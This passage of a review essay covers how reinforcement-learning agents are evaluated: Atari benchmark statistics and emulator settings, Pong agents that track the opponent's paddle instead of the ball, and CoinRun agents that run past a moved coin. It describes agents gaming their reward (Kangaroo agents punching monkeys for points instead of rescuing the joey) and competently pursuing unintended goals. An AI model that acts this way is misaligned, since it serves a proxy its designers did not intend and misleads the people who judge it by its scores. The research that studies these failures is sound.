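Feigenbaum and colleagues draw 95% bootstrap intervals around all three results. Han and colleagues' 50-run interval for BBF provides a rough check on how wide these should be. It extends about 0.035 to either side, and uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so five runs should give about ±0.11. The interval for the difference between two such agents should be about ±0.16. Chance could plausibly produce MeanQ-BBF's 0.12 lead over BBF, but it is a less likely explanation for the 0.24 lead over Scaled BBF. The mean scores calculated from Feigenbaum and colleagues' game-by-game table are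 also almost equal, at 2.00 for MeanQ-BBF and 1.97 for BBF.

The scaled BBF result raises the same question about tuning as the SimPLe dispute. Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network but kept its published settings, so their result shows that widening the network fails with those settings. A retuned version might do better.

### Settings that change the game

Bootstrap intervals are comparable only if the agents played the same game. Several layers of software connect an agent to the Atari emulator, and each has options that change the task. Castro trained DQN five times on each of the Atari-5 games and found that the set of available actions and the treatment of lost lives could have a large effect on its scores, as could frame skip and frame stacking.

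The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. An agent can exploit this by memorising a good sequence. To demonstrate the problem, Machado and colleagues used a program called the Brute, which follows the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix to DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 on Space Invaders to DQN's 673. DQN did better on the other three games they tried.

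Machado and colleagues made the emulator less predictable by adding sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. When they trained the Brute and DQN under this rule, the Brute's average scores fell sharply, to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN's barely changed, at 3,123 and 687. This is good evidence that DQN responds to what is on the screen. The older safeguard, starting each episode with a random number of idle steps, is much weaker because the rest of the game remains deterministic.

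Most researchers now set frame skip and frame stacking to 4, so the emulator repeats each action for four frames and the network's four stacked images cover about a quarter of a second. Bellemare and colleagues originally used a frame skip of 5. A lower frame skip gives the agent finer control but requires more decisions for the same amount of play.

**The discount factor.** Frame skip changes how much a given discount factor γ reduces the value of a delayed reward. With a frame skip of 4 and γ = 0.99, a reward ten seconds away is 150 steps away and keeps 22% of its value. With no frame skip, it is 600 steps away and keeps 0.2%. Because γ sets the weight of later rewards, two agents trained with different values of γ optimize different objectives. Castro recommends that papers state the values used in both training and evaluation.

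Clipping rewards, as DQN does, teaches an agent to prefer frequent rewards to large ones. Bellemare and colleagues instead divided all rewards in a game by the size of the first one the agent received, which preserves their relative sizes.

**Reduced action sets.** Many of the console's 18 actions have no separate effect in a given game. Most software removes the duplicates by default, which leaves eight actions in Phoenix, for example. This gives the agent some knowledge of the game that it would otherwise have to learn. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) therefore kept all 18 actions in every game.

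Many Atari games give the player several lives. Mnih and colleagues ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, but scored it on whole games. The agent therefore learns as if no reward could follow a death, which may teach it to avoid dying but also keeps it from learning the value of its remaining lives. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the number of lives is game-specific information.

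Popular software libraries have different defaults for this last setting. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end an episode when the agent loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 also press the fire button automatically in games that need it to start, so their agents don't have to learn to press it. Two researchers using different libraries could run the same algorithm with default settings and get different scores for reasons that neither of their papers mentions.

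### Which algorithm scores higher, and why

With enough runs, matching settings and a sound confidence interval, researchers can establish that one algorithm outscores another on a given benchmark, as Agarwal and colleagues did for DER and CURL. More runs do not explain why the scores differ. A thousand runs of the Brute on the deterministic version of Asterix would produce a very precise estimate of a high score, but researchers could not tell from that estimate that the program was replaying a memorised sequence. Machado and colleagues exposed this weakness by changing the game.

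Explanations of why a new algorithm works need similar care. Feigenbaum and colleagues attribute MeanQ-BBF's results to averaging, which should make the value estimates less noisy. But MeanQ-BBF also gives each copy of the network its own store of experience, and it drops both the slowly updated copy that BBF uses for training targets and BBF's correction for overestimated values. Because all these changes were made together, the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

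Researchers can separate them by changing one component at a time. Van Hasselt and colleagues did this for DER and found that returning to one update every four steps hurt it more than reducing the steps of reward from 20 to 5. That result helps explain why DER learns quickly, but it concerns the training procedure and doesn't show which features of the screen the trained agents use to choose their actions.

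## Pong and other Atari games made easier

Pong is one of the simplest video games, and good agents win it almost 21–0. An agent can tell roughly how high the ball is by looking at the opponent's paddle, which the computer moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. So an agent that wins may not be watching the ball itself.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found agents that do this. They used SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size, instead of the image. Fixed functions then compute relations between objects, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no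 tests. In Skiing, for example, the agent turns right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

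Two altered versions of the game tested whether ordinary pixel-based agents had the same habit. In one, the opponent plays normally but is invisible, and in the other it stands still after returning the ball. With the opponent hidden, both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to about the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible and the rules had not changed. The pixel-based agents had been trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and DQN agents showed similar drops.

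Agents could play well without the shortcut. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects, the resulting agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the hidden opponent.

### Why saliency maps missed the shortcut

Researchers had already examined Pong agents with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output. One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the screen, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole screen. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which people took as a sign that the agents were attending to the right things.

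The maps may have been accurate, but they show only where the network is sensitive, not what it does with the information. An agent that aims for the ball and occasionally checks the opponent could produce the same map as one that takes the ball's height from the opponent and uses the ball only for timing. A person looking at the map is likely to assume the first strategy, because that is how a person would play.

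Atrey, Clary and Jensen had proposed a way to check such assumptions in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020). They treat an explanation drawn from a saliency map as a hypothesis, use it to predict what would happen if an object in the game were different, and then make that change. Hiding the opponent in Pong is a test of this kind. After testing three types of saliency map on Atari games, they concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

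### Why test agents on easier games

Researchers had been altering Atari games for some years. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tested DQN agents on the alternative modes and difficulty levels built into the original games, and found that the agents often did poorly on versions they had not trained on. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) showed that networks made bad decisions in situations only slightly different from those they normally reached.

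An agent's score may fall on a harder version of a game because the agent relied on a cue that no longer works, or because the new version demands more skill. Making the game easier rules out the second explanation. An agent that plays Freeway by watching for gaps between cars should have no trouble when the cars stop moving.

Blüml and colleagues built a set of such tests called HackAtari. Because the source code of the games is not public, their software edits the console's memory while a game runs. To make the opponent in Pong stand still, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value shows that the ball is heading toward the agent, the software overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. HackAtari has more than 224 variations, most meant to simplify the game. Some change only colours, while others remove enemies or stop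 objects from moving.

The paper tests six algorithms that learn from pixels (DQN, its descendants C51, MDQN and i-DQN, PPO, and IMPALA). Each agent trained for 200 million frames on the original game and received no further training on the variations. The main comparison covers 17 games. The paper gives the number of variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and its full table lists 32.

The researchers also tested whether the variations were easier for people. They recruited participants online and assigned each person one of 15 games. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The paper is again inconsistent, giving the number of participants as 128 in the description of the study and 134 in the results. Each game had at least eight participants.

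### What happened to the scores

Blüml and colleagues measure the change in performance relative to random play:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

A result of 0% means no change, and −100% means the agent does no better than random play on the new version. In Pong, where random play scores −20.6 on both versions, DQN fell from 19 to −15 when the opponent stood still. Its margin over random play shrank from 39.6 points to 5.6, a change of −86%.

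The table gives average scores for some of the games in the human study.

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: player's figure turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
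| River Raid: shooting restricted | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Star Gunner: mountains disappear | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, but the agents mostly did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Nine of those losses are clear. The tenth, on Bowling, appears only because performance is measured relative to random play, whose score rose from 63 to 90 while IMPALA's rose from 45 to 62.

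Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 variations because they expected people to do well on them and most agents did badly, so the set is not a fair sample of possible changes. Some of the other variations caused little trouble. PPO, for example, scored 391 on ordinary Breakout and 413 when all the blocks were red. Across all the variations, IMPALA's interquartile mean stayed above the human reference. So agents can handle some small changes, but an agent with an excellent score can still fail at others that most people would barely notice.

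Comparing variations can also help identify which cue an agent relies on. PPO's Breakout score fell to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, so its play depended on how those objects looked but not on the colour of the blocks.

### Were the people and the agents taking the same test?

The human study differs from the test of the agents in important ways. Participants could keep learning while they played the variation, but the agents' networks were fixed. Participants also played the original first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. And they were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while many of the agents were near the top of the scale.

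The percentages can therefore exaggerate the contrast. On the altered version of Pong, DQN's −15 was not far below the human average of −12. In Boxing, people and agents ended up at almost the same score, after people improved and the agents' scores fell sharply. The human gains are also uncertain on many games, since the 95% intervals for the old and new scores overlap on nine of the 15. However, the argument only requires that people did not get much worse.

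IMPALA outscored the human participants on 12 of the 15 original games, but on only five of the variations. The participants had practised for a few dozen minutes, yet their skill carried over to the changed games better than the agent's did.

Two of the variations may not have been easier. In Bank Heist, two police cars constantly chase the player, although each robbery also earns more. People did slightly worse, and all the pixel-based agents tested on the game scored 0. In Ms. Pac-Man, people lost about 37% of their margin over random play. Blüml and colleagues suggest that they were tired or had learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people, like the agents, were relying on something specific to the training game. But the agents lost more, between 67% and 98%.

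People also know from experience that a boxer's colour doesn't affect how he fights and that a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one. The agents couldn't learn that colour was irrelevant, because colours never changed this way in their training games. This helps explain the gap between people and agents and makes the agents' failures less surprising. But it doesn't improve the agents' ability to handle the changes, which is what Blüml and colleagues set out to measure.

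### Missing cues and unfamiliar screens

A screen that looks simpler to a person can still be very unfamiliar to a network. If a Pong agent fails when the opponent's paddle disappears, it may have been using that paddle to locate the ball. But it may also have been following the ball itself, and the missing paddle could have disrupted its choice of action by producing activations unlike any that occurred in training.

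The version in which the opponent stands still is better evidence for the shortcut. All the usual objects are on the screen and look normal, and the main difference is that the opponent's height no longer follows the ball's. Five of the six pixel-based algorithms fell to final scores between −13 and −18 on this version. The test is imperfect because the agent still sees combinations of positions that were rare in training. A more direct test would be to move the opponent's paddle independently of the ball and check whether the agent's paddle follows the opponent's.

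Other failures are harder to explain by a single misleading cue. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score by almost 90%. It is hard to see how the shields' exact position could have stood in for a rule that DQN was meant to learn. More likely, DQN had learned responses tied to precise arrangements of the screen, which worked less well once the arrangement shifted.

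In Freeway, when all the cars stopped, IMPALA scored slightly higher than before, while PPO fell from 31 to 8. In another variation, where the cars stop at the edge of the screen, PPO's score rose to 39 and IMPALA's fell to 11. Both changes seem to make the road easier to cross, but a different agent is more robust in each, so a single variation is a poor basis for a general ranking.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

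If agents rely too much on the appearance of the screen, one possible remedy is to give them the objects directly. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO, and found that colour changes barely affected them. After one colour change in River Raid, the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 16,186 to 368, while the score of an agent that saw only masks marking the objects went from 7,958 to 7,850. This robustness is partly built in, since the masks contain no colour.

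Changes to the gameplay were still a problem for most object-based agents. The decision-tree SCoBots did best. Their performance fell by 20% overall, and by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games in the human study. Unlike pixel-based agents, they did not have to recognise objects themselves, because the software read the objects from the console's memory.

Most object-based agents receive the absolute coordinates of objects, measured from a corner of the screen. In the game Asterix, a cauldron just to the right of the player therefore has different coordinates on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response many times. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) instead subtracted the player's position from that of every object, so a cauldron 5 pixels to the right of the player has the same coordinates on every platform.

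They trained agents on 13 games, with five runs each, using either a simple network or a transformer, an architecture that can relate each object to all the others. With the transformer, relative coordinates raised the interquartile mean from 0.54 to 1.10 of the human reference. Each agent then faced one HackAtari variation on each of ten games, and separately a test that shifted the whole picture slightly within the frame. The average scores for Pong were:

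| What the agent receives | Original | Opponent hidden | Picture shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17 | 17 | −19 |
| Absolute coordinates, simple network | 18 | −19 | −9 |
| Absolute coordinates, transformer | 18 | −20 | −15 |
| Relative coordinates, simple network | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Relative coordinates, transformer | 13 | 14 | 14 |

In the first row, a pixel-based PPO agent played just as well without seeing the opponent, which conflicts with the 2024 result. The two experiments used different PPO software, and the later agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 20 million, but neither paper tests whether these differences explain the conflict. Evidently, only some pixel-based agents learn the shortcut. The agent in the first row also lost almost every point when the picture shifted, so playing well without seeing the opponent did not mean that it could follow the ball robustly.

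The rows for relative coordinates are also surprising. These agents receive the vertical distance between the paddles directly, the same quantity that the SCoBot's tree had used, but they did not depend on it. An agent therefore may not use a shortcut even when its input makes the shortcut easy to read.

Across the ten variations, the pixel-based agent lost 7% of its performance, compared with 4% for the transformer with relative coordinates. The 7% loss is much smaller than the losses in the 2025 results, but most of the variations were different, and the figure is again an interquartile mean, which discards the bottom quarter of scores. The pixel-based agent kept most of its score on eight games and collapsed on Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, and those two collapses fall largely in the discarded quarter. The agents with relative coordinates also failed in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, because their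 list of objects doesn't include the walls and subtracting the player's position can't supply that information.

Most of this recent evidence, including the work that found the shortcut and the work that complicates that finding, comes from an overlapping group of researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Tests by other groups would help establish how common these failures are.

### Cues, strategies and understanding

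Some drops in score have little to do with how an agent reads the screen. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so she could climb safely. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, but all six pixel-based agents, which had scored between 6,244 and 14,269 on the original, fell below 100.

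The agents had learned to do what the reward favoured, not what the game's designers intended, and had probably not mistaken one object for another. Delfosse and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. This strategy earns nothing when there are no monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues gave SCoBots an extra reward for getting closer to the joey, the agents learned to complete the level.

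The drop in Kangaroo is good evidence that the agents had a narrow strategy, but weak evidence that they misunderstood the original game, since that strategy was a very effective way to score. The same may be true of Seaquest, where C51, PPO and IMPALA scored 0 once the enemies were gone. The player can still earn points by rescuing divers, but an agent that earned its points by shooting would have had little reason to learn to rescue them.

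Blüml and colleagues argue more broadly that the agents have not formed the kind of representations that Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, which would let them apply past experience to new situations. Their results strongly support the claim that the agents fail to apply past experience in this way, but the claim about representations is harder to establish from scores alone. A Pong network could encode the ball's position accurately, choose its actions based on the opponent's position, and fail the test just as badly as a network with no information about the ball. Distinguishing between these two networks requires examining their activations.

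Better behavioural tests can at least narrow down the cause of a failure. HackAtari can only change what the console keeps in memory, so it mostly disables parts of a game. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote 45 Atari games from scratch in *JAXtari* so that researchers can edit the rules. They can move the ladders in Kangaroo, for instance, or penalise the agent for punching. The rewritten games are not exact copies, but PPO agents learn them in a similar way to the originals.

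The JAXtari team also tested PPO agents on altered versions of 15 of these games, with three runs each. The agents did worse on most of the modifications, including some simplifications and some that only replaced the images of objects. The researchers did not compare the agents with humans this time, so they relied on their own judgement about which changes make a game easier. They warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, and recommend reporting these separately from changes to appearance.

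An agent can play 100 million steps of the new games from pixels in about half an hour on average, using one graphics processor. This speed makes it practical to vary colours, positions and rules during training as well as afterwards. An agent trained on such variations would have a chance to learn which features of the screen don't matter, so its failure on a new variation would be more informative than the failure of an agent that had seen only one version of the game.

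## CoinRun with the coin moved

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a game that trains agents on varied levels, in 2019. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps and lava, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level, so researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on levels it has never seen. The Procgen suite, which followed in 2020, includes a slightly different CoinRun. Both address the complaint that agents are tested on the same levels they trained on.

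### What a score on new levels establishes

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, but on new levels the agents trained on 100 levels completed only 63%, compared with 74% for those trained on 1,000 and 99.3% for those trained on 100,000. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using irrelevant background objects to track its position.

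A high score on new levels rules out this kind of memorisation. The agent must have learned to handle gaps and enemies wherever they appear, which is more than an ordinary Atari score can show. The test only covers what the generator varies, though. CoinRun's generator changes the level's layout but always puts the coin at the end.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent mostly ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often went straight past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

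They counted two kinds of failure: reaching the end without the coin, and dying or getting stuck before reaching either. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Judging by the published chart, 2% was enough to cut this failure to about a third. If anything, agents died or got stuck more often, perhaps because fetching a coin from an awkward spot is harder than running right.

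In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different random seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained on the ordinary game again scored poorly when the coin was in the middle of the level. They scored almost the same when the researchers made the coin invisible, so they must have collected coins mostly by accident.

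Shah and colleagues also widened the range of coin positions in training. Agents trained with the coin at only three positions, spaced 10% of the level's length apart across the last fifth of the level, learned to collect it anywhere in the level.

Agents sometimes collect the moved coin by accident, which can make the basic result easy to miss. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way as Koch and colleagues and found that it collected the moved coin on 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A program that chose randomly among three rightward moves, without any input from the screen, collected it on 55.5%. The difference could easily come from the trained agent dying less often.

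### Skill without the intended goal

Researchers now call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version of the moved-coin work, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish it from a loss of skill, such as when they change the contrast of the images the agent sees and its abilities fail to carry over. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle were closer to a loss of skill, since most of them started losing.

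An agent that keeps its skill can do more damage than one that loses it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it around the obstacles, collecting penalties, and did far worse than random play. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and was penalised much less.

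CoinRun's level generator always puts the coin at the right end of the level, so an agent that reaches the end also gets the reward for reaching the coin. A policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end can therefore get identical scores on a million held-out levels from the same generator, and testing on more of them would not show which goal a policy has learned. The scores can differ only on levels where the coin is somewhere else, which the generator never produces.

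Koch and colleagues say that an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. This definition doesn't require the network to contain an explicit statement of the goal.

The 2022 version makes this more precise by calculating how well two families of explanation predict a path through a grid. The path could come from something heading for a particular square, or from a simple rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that went efficiently to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for paths that wandered because the starting point had changed. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, so the calculation shows that the distinction can be measured, but not that the CoinRun agent would pass the same test.

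### Was the agent wrong?

In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. It may therefore seem unfair to call the agent's goal wrong. Koch and colleagues accept this and say that it is what makes the problem difficult. Shah and colleagues likewise say that the feedback was underspecified rather than incorrect.

I think the objection is right about the agent, because what it learned was consistent with its evidence. "Wrong" here can only mean different from what the designers intended. But the objection also makes the score less informative, because a score based on a reward that can't distinguish between two goals can't distinguish between them either.

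It also doesn't explain why the agent learned to run to the end rather than seek the coin. Koch and colleagues suggest that "move right" is simpler to carry out than "find the coin". They got a similar result in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Reaching the corner is harder than reaching the end of a CoinRun level, because the agent has to find a route through the maze, so simplicity of action may not be the whole explanation.

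In other experiments the reward did distinguish the goals. Koch and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless, before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

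Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid with apples, monsters and shields. Agents gained a point for each apple and lost one to monsters, while shields earned nothing but protected them. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields when they could have collected apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced a grid without monsters, stopped collecting shields once the monsters were gone. The agents trained on 25-step episodes had enough information to tell that shields earned no points, but treating them as valuable had barely reduced their score during training.

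### Inside a CoinRun network

Hilton and colleagues had studied a CoinRun agent's network in detail a year before Koch and colleagues moved the coin, so we can ask whether examining it could have predicted the result. Their agent, trained for about 2 billion steps, failed about one in 200 new levels. Its network produced a policy and a value estimate, which was the agent's estimated chance of completing the level, with later success counting for less. Many learning algorithms train both, and researchers call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic.

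Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides an output among the activations of a hidden layer. The contribution of activation aᵢ to the value estimate F is

aᵢ × the average of ∂F/∂aᵢ as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values

and the contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and what it would be if the whole layer were silent. The researchers then grouped the activations into features and looked at what each one responded to. They found features for buzzsaws, enemies and coins, among other things. Coins generally raised the estimate, and enemies lowered it.

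They checked some of these findings by intervention. After they edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. So the network did use this feature to avoid buzzsaws. It must have had other ways of detecting them, because making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.2%.

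They did not try the same edit on the coin feature. If an agent that couldn't see coins had still finished nearly every level, that would have strongly suggested that it didn't need to see them. They noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network could split the credit between them in many ways. For example, it could add 1% to its estimate for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. They offered this to explain some puzzling attributions, not to predict what the agent would do if the coin moved.

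The researchers who moved the coin later tested Hilton and colleagues' published network in their altered game, and it also ran past the coin. The comparison is imperfect because their game was based on the Procgen version, which lacks the small squares showing the agent's speed that this network had seen throughout its training. The coin's position was therefore not the only unfamiliar thing on the screen.

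A positive attribution to the coin was therefore a poor guide to behaviour. One reason may be that the value estimate and the policy can learn different things. Koch and colleagues compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images, with and without a coin, at different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases, so the policy had learned to go right even where the value estimate fell.

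Hilton and colleagues note that coins never appeared in the left half of the picture during training, because the agent is always in the centre of the screen and the coin was always ahead of it. An agent that leaves a coin behind may therefore also be failing, in part, to recognise it on the left. This can't explain why agents run past coins still in front of them, but it makes the distinction between lost skill and wrong goal less clear than the definitions suggest.

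Hilton and colleagues proposed that networks develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction when training is varied enough at that level. Two of the researchers judged about 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 game levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The team called these ratings subjective and the hypothesis "highly unproven". If the hypothesis is right, the moved-coin result is less surprising, because training never placed the coin anywhere but the end of the level.

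### Training that separates the goals

Varying the coin's position in training is the obvious remedy, and it worked for two groups using different algorithms. The difficulty is knowing what to vary, because a designer would think of moving the coin only after noticing the ambiguity.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the agent after training, without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their method, ACE, compared images from 50 levels with moved coins to rewarded and unrewarded images from the original game, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them after seeing an example of each, and the agent trained on moved-coin levels for another 100,000 steps using the chosen function. It then collected the coin on 71.7% of levels, while an agent that pursued both candidates, without the human choice,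 collected it on 65.4%. Both results improve on the standard agent's 59.1%, but that agent had no extra practice on the altered levels, and ACE is a company's proprietary algorithm, which makes the results hard for others to check.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead changed how training chooses its levels. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return it misses there:

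regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. A policy that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it may produce that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the levels that distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end are rare enough.

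Minimax regret training adds an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent's policy is to run to the end, the adversary would choose levels with the coin elsewhere, where the regret can be close to 1. The agent then has to learn to collect the coin to reduce its regret. In theory, a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels, including one where the coin is moved in every level.

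Their experiments used grid mazes rather than CoinRun, with the cheese usually in one corner. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that went to the corner. Current regret-based methods did so less often, but did not always remove the problem. The guarantee also depends on a generator that can produce the informative levels and a reward that is correct on them. It would not help with the original CoinRun, because that generator never moves the coin.

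Where designers can't train on the relevant situations, they might at least try to predict what an agent will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, some with one goal and most with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times each, and recorded which one it reached first. They summarised its choices by giving every object a score s, so that

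probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training. A goal from the first stage of training often still influenced an agent after the second stage. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history, including for kinds of training not used to fit the model.

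Such predictions may not transfer easily between environments. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to colour, but an agent that Koch and colleagues had trained to find a yellow gem consistently chose a yellow star over a red gem.

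## What Atari networks encode about the game

If a Pong agent fails when its opponent stands still, a probe could show whether the agent has encoded the ball's position anyway. Researchers would need to know the ball's true position on every frame. Atari games suit this kind of test because the console keeps that information in its memory.

In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) argued that understanding what agents learn is as important as raising their scores. They released trained networks from seven algorithms on 55 games, including copies saved at human-level scores, so that others could compare the internals of agents that play about equally well. They also mapped the contents of the console's memory during play in Seaquest. A2C, which learns by gradient descent, and ES, which evolves its weights, reached similar situations and settled on the same mediocre strategy,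 while Ape-X, a stronger relative of DQN, reached different situations. The researchers also found a unit in an Ape-X network that responded strongly to submarines.

### Labels from the console's memory

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, took labels for probes from the console's memory. Hobbyists had reconstructed and annotated the code of some games, and Anand and colleagues used their notes to work out which of the 128 bytes hold which variables. Their software, AtariARI, covers 22 games and 308 variables and supplies the true values with every frame. Pong has six variables: the ball's two coordinates, the heights of the two paddles, and the two scores. Breakout has 35, most of which record whether a particular block is still there.

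A byte can take 256 values, so each probe is a linear classifier with 256 possible answers. Anand and colleagues trained the probes on 35,000 frames and tested them on 10,000 others, after removing duplicate frames and variables that hardly changed. They report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how often a predicted value is correct with how many of its true occurrences the probe finds.

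The benchmark compares networks that learn from game frames without any reward. On frames from random play, ST-DIM, the method introduced with the benchmark, averaged 0.68, and a network trained directly on the labels averaged 0.82. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.14, but an untrained network with random weights reached 0.44. Its filters scramble the picture but preserve some of the information in it, and a linear probe can recover part of that. Small objects such as balls and missiles were the hardest to read, averaging 0.19 for the untrained network and 0.51 for ST-DIM.

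### A perfect Pong score with a poor probe result

Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO to play for reward. The table shows five of the games and the average over all 22. All the probes used frames from the PPO agents' play.

| Game | Agent's score | Most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent's network | Network trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
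| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Average, 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

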